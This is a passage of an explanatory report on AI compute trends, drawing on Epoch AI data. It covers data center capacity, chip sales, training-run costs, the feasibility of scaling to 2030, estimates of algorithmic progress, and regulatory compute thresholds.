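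The cooling estimates fall between 77% and 118% of known values, but the comparison is not fully independent because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of those values. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. When staff mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW.

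By December 2026 the tracker covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. At Epoch AI's standard figure of $38 billion per GW, they would have cost about $600 billion to build. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.246 GW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

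Compute at the largest single data center has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. The trend uses only ten observations, and simulated errors in the data give growth rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. The published table also includes a leftover row, "TEST for cooling quantities", that duplicates Google's Omaha site. The row doesn't affect the record, but adding up the table would count Omaha twice.

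A separate dataset estimates how many AI chips companies have sold, mainly by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia's B300 brought in about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which at $43,000 a chip implies sales of 541,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon, which repeat the same volumes in consecutive quarters. Total sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

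### The cost of a training run

A developer uses a cluster for many purposes over several years, so charging its whole price to one model would overstate that model's cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, instead charged each run for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts, and then added electricity. They assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which newer chips offer more performance per dollar. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, the charge for a run of t years is

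hardware cost = purchase price × (1 − 2^(−t/2))

A $30,000 chip used for a 100-day run would thus add about $2,700 to the model's cost. The hardware total also includes servers and networking.

By this method, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train and Gemini Ultra about $30 million. Costs for the most expensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Electricity was a small part of the total. Cottier and colleagues also estimated research staff pay for a few models and found that it made up 29% to 49% of development costs.

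Epoch AI's later estimate for the period since 2020 is 3.5x a year. This fits the other trends, because compute for frontier language models grew 5x a year over the same period, and dividing that by a 1.4x gain in price-performance gives about 3.6x.

### The 2030 projection

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether growth of 4x a year could physically continue to the end of the decade. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* considers four possible limits: power, chips, data and latency. For each, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could devote to one run, and the compute this would allow. The tightest limit determines the largest feasible run. Epoch AI assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that a single run could use about 10% to 40% of the available power or chips.

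| Limit | What would be available in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW, spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Enough time to process the batches in sequence | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts.

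Epoch AI expected US data center capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. That is only 2 GW more than the 6 GW needed. If capacity grew 12% a year instead, it would reach only 79 GW, and the largest run would get about 5 GW.

The data limit follows from the 6 × parameters × tokens formula. Epoch AI assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of how to get the best model from a given amount of compute. With D tokens, the largest run is 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3 × D² FLOP. The 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would therefore allow about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 would need about 820 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI expected images and video to make up the difference. At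 60 tokens per parameter, Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's models, the same text would allow only 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out data generated by models, which could relax the limit.

Latency limits the size of a training run because a model must finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and each batch has to pass through the layers in order. Adding chips can't shorten these delays indefinitely. For a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens, one version of the calculation gives a maximum of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, far above the other limits.

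Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit and chips next. Growth of 4x a year for six years, starting from 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would reach the same figure. The study did not cover whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

### How the projection has held up

Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. American AI data centers already have about 25 GW, close to the 30 GW projected for 2030, if the tracker's 15.7 GW is 46% of the world total and 72% of that total is in the United States. Because the tracker's coverage is uncertain, the American figure could be anywhere from 14 to 38 GW. The estimate also assumes that untracked sites get as much computing per watt as tracked ones. A later forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute put the largest training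 runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, consistent with the original projection of 6 GW.

Chip supply is also ahead of what the projection required. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that one company could obtain that many only if the world had about 100 million. At recent growth rates, the world total will pass 100 million during 2027.

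That growth is slowing. Epoch AI estimates that global computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The estimate comes from a trend line fitted to quarterly chip sales rather than the total stock of chips, and it includes an exceptional 2023, when quarterly sales grew about 6x after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Their growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

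The stock of chips responds to such a change with a delay. It tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year were about 13.3 million. If sales grow 2.5x a year from then on, they add 33 million in 2026 and the stock grows 2.7x. In 2027 the stock grows 2.6x, and its growth rate continues to fall toward 2.5x. In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth in compute capacity over the past year at 2.6x.

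Longer training runs, which supplied a third of past growth, will also stop adding to it. A developer who wants the best model by a fixed date can start early and have more time, or start later with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget. If these improvements multiply what a new run can achieve by e^g each year, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. The best length is therefore one year if the combined improvement is 2.7x a year, and six months if it is 7.4x. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario uses the six-month limit.

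Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* takes one year as the practical maximum for a training run and estimates that frontier runs will reach it around March 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 4.8x to 3.2x a year unless developers added hardware faster.

Clusters are also taking longer to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported build times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks. Colossus 2 went from no operating capacity in February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents that October. Meta's much larger Hyperion site was in the tracker's records by December 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents until January 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half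 of 2027. Developers can get around this by connecting several sites, but because lead times are long, they must still commit money before they know how well the previous generation of models will sell.

### How much room is left

A training run uses some share of the world's chips for some length of time, so

growth of the largest run = growth of the chip stock × growth of its share × growth of its length

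The largest run's share of the stock can't exceed 100%, and its length has a practical limit of about a year. Higher utilization could add a factor of two or three at most. Once developers have used up these sources of growth, the largest run can grow only as fast as the stock.

Individual runs are still far from that point. Training Grok 4 would have taken about 145,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, just over 1% of the roughly 11 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by mid-2025. Even if spending on chips stopped growing after 2026, a 1.3x annual gain in price-performance would bring the stock to about 320 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 20 million, or about 6% of that stock. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a facility at $30 billion per gigawatt of power, so a 6 GW cluster would cost around $180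 billion.

The leading companies together have less room to grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. If the two companies started from 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's stock grew 3x, they would have about 80% within five years. If the stock grew 2.5x a year, they would reach that share in three years.

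After that, continued growth of 4x a year would require total AI investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Funding was already getting tighter in June 2026, when Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A case study of Anthropic that August, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, still concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

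A developer can also enlarge its biggest training run without buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which is more compute than Anthropic used to train most of its models that year, takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or about 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Anthropic could train a model with ten times that much compute, but it would have fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

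## Using the trends in regulation and in forecasts of AI progress

Regulators use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny, and forecasters use it to predict what future models will be able to do. Both have to allow for algorithmic progress, since better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. The usual way to do this is to use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods are now ten times as efficient as in 2023, a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP in 2023 terms.

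### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Larger models and more data both reduce the loss. To add time, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially:

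effective N = N × e^(n × years)
effective D = D × e^(d × years)

Under the equation, a newer model can reach a lower loss than an older one with the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Fitting the equation to the 231 models gives n and d, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

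Over the ten years from the start of 2014 to the end of 2023, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000x. Ho and colleagues used 22,000x. Physical compute doubled about every six months and so grew about a million-fold, which means that effective compute grew by

1,000,000 × 22,000 = 22 billion

On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth. However, the 22,000x figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000x, and some recent methods may not help small models much.

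A later study used benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families. Each family used a single training recipe, so compute varied while the methods stayed the same. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

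This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give 4x a year, the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The data covers three model families from one company, which is little evidence for a rate that so many forecasts use.

### The dispute over higher estimates

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, found much faster progress. For each level of capability, Scher took the models that had each reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year across levels, and by a weighted average of 57x. Individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x, and Scher's overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

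A commenter on Scher's post objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to compensate for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16x and the average fell to 44x. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the spread between levels made the method unreliable. Even so, the commenter predicted that a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a developer would match its score with about one-thirteenth of the compute.

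Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figure is for catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up have an advantage because they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and the larger model's compute doesn't count toward their total. Progress at the frontier, where no better model exists to copy, is probably slower. A regulator who wants to know when a small developer could reproduce a dangerous capability needs the catch-up rate. The estimates of 3x to 6x seem more relevant for predicting the best models.

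Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and offers a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It also describes a serious criticism that Parker Whitfill of MIT made of the 2024 study. The study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and dropping that assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress also comes from better data, because developers now filter their training data carefully and generate much of it with other models.

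### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have had extra obligations since August 2025. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Two federal thresholds of 10^26 FLOP no longer apply. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which contained one of them. In May 2025, his administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that contained the other.

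The difference between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP matters for current models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training compute falls between the two.

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's data on notable models to forecast how many. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1x a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection, with support and input from an official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The table shows the median number of models released by the end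 of each year, with 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning:

| | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 |

Epoch AI's scenarios for the last figure range from 61, if investment stalls, to 528. Both projections leave out models that are not notable, so they probably undercount models well below the frontier. They may overcount models above 10^26 FLOP if other developers mostly stay below that level, as Anthropic does. Kumar and Manning also projected a median of two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. No such model is publicly known, although their interval includes zero.

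Regulators could keep the number of covered models manageable by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of 10 of the largest, with little change through 2028. If Grok 4 is the largest run, a cutoff at a tenth of its compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

But a threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt increasingly capable models, because algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to lower their thresholds for this reason. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls tenfold in about two years. At Scher's median of 16x, it takes ten months. Developers could eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Regulators therefore have reason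 to raise the threshold as the number of models grows and to lower it as methods improve, and they can't do both with a single threshold.

### The case for thresholds and Epoch AI's critique

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds in 2024. They see compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine closely, rather than as a measure of danger. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before they train it, so the rules can apply before anyone deploys the model. Outsiders can check the figure against the chips and time used. The burden also falls on companies that can afford it, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

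Epoch AI published a critique in 2025 with co-authors from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model. Since then, reinforcement learning has given much larger gains per FLOP. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason at length. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the score very little.

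The comparison somewhat overstates the return to training, because o1 also uses more compute to answer each question. But a threshold based on training compute also misses this extra compute, so the regulatory problem remains.

Other compute goes uncounted, including what developers use to train the larger "teacher" model in distillation and the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pretraining budget. The EU's rules count the compute used for synthetic data, but Biden's order did not, and neither does Epoch AI in its database. Tools such as web search and code execution also make a deployed model more capable without further training.

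Epoch AI did not recommend abandoning thresholds, since the most capable models would probably still be among those with the most compute. It suggested research into better compute metrics, and combining compute with benchmarks and expert testing. It also suggested regulating particular applications, or whole companies, instead of individual models. Adjusting the threshold periodically would be enough if only pretraining methods were improving, but it can't correct for a total that mixes kinds of compute with very different returns.

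Company-level rules seem the most promising of these, because they don't require deciding which FLOP belong to which model. They would also cover a developer that spends heavily on experiments but keeps each final training run small. Testing is still necessary to find out whether a particular model is dangerous.

### From a compute trend to a forecast

A forecast of AI progress based on compute usually has three parts: a projection of physical compute, a rate of algorithmic progress, and a rule that converts effective compute into capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines the first two by multiplying growth in hardware performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency, and estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year. The third part is harder because nobody knows how much effective compute a given ability requires.

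Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with 50% reliability, counted in the time they take a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)
dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

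In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. In the second equation, efficiency improves faster when researchers have more compute E for experiments. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as efficiency rises.

When experiment compute grows steadily, the second equation implies that efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, and F is a power law with exponent γ, then

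growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The formula makes the time horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute, with both rates measured logarithmically. If compute growth slowed from 4x to 2x a year, its logarithmic rate would halve, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028. Their model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the existing trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

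The assumption most open to challenge is that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. It rules out a scenario in which AI systems doing research improve their own methods ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as an input, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so ordinary hiring makes little difference. This check doesn't cover a sudden abundance of AI researchers, which could make a large difference.

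Evidence for the power law comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope fits both fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the returns seem to fall at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for this makes the delays longer, with a one-week time horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that also uses Epoch AI's benchmark data, simply extends the trend. At 5x a year, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute by 2030. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, over seven times the run that Epoch AI considers feasible by then. The report puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at 2x to 6x a year, which compound to between 32x and about 7,800x over five years. The uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency is therefore far larger than the gap between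 the two compute projections.

### Whether compute and methods can be separated

Multiplying the two growth rates assumes they are independent, but they may not be, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most innovations would never have happened without cheaper compute, because researchers short of it make small adjustments with no lasting value. Historical data can't easily settle this, since compute and methods improved at the same time.

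Experiments suggest a second connection between compute and algorithmic progress. Much of what looks like steady invention may come from two innovations whose benefits grew with the size of training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these innovations had cut the compute needed by less than 10x. The switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, gave a gain that grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, that switch and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data make up 88% of the gain the paper could account for, measured in logarithms. But the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the extrapolation runs to about 10^23.

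*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids the statistical problem by estimating the return to compute among models with the same recipe. This separates the effects of compute and methods on a model's score, but it can't show whether researchers would have found the methods with less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether newer methods had raised the return to compute and found no statistically significant change. But all the estimated changes were positive, so the test is only weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues.

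*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) replies instead that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them, and they might have found others that work at small scale. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, because leading developers have had rapidly growing compute throughout the period. Anthropic's recent models show that the frontier can advance without larger training runs, but they don't show that this is possible without more compute for research.

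Forecasts depend heavily on whether methods improve more slowly when compute growth slows. Suppose compute grows 4x a year and methods improve 3x a year, so effective compute grows 12x a year, and then compute growth slows to 2x. If methods keep improving at 3x, effective compute grows 6x a year, or about 7,800x over five years. If progress in methods slows in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, methods improve only 1.7x a year, and effective compute grows about 500x over the same five years.

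Takeoff models, which estimate how fast AI would improve once it automates AI research, are sensitive to the same question. Their central quantity is r, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress can speed up without more chips if r is above 1, but the process fades if r is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x a year roughly doubles r for the same research effort. However, if larger training runs produced much of the measured gain, these models overstate researchers' contribution and r is too high. Epoch AI's review concludes that acceleration without more chips is less likely than its author had thought, but still possible.
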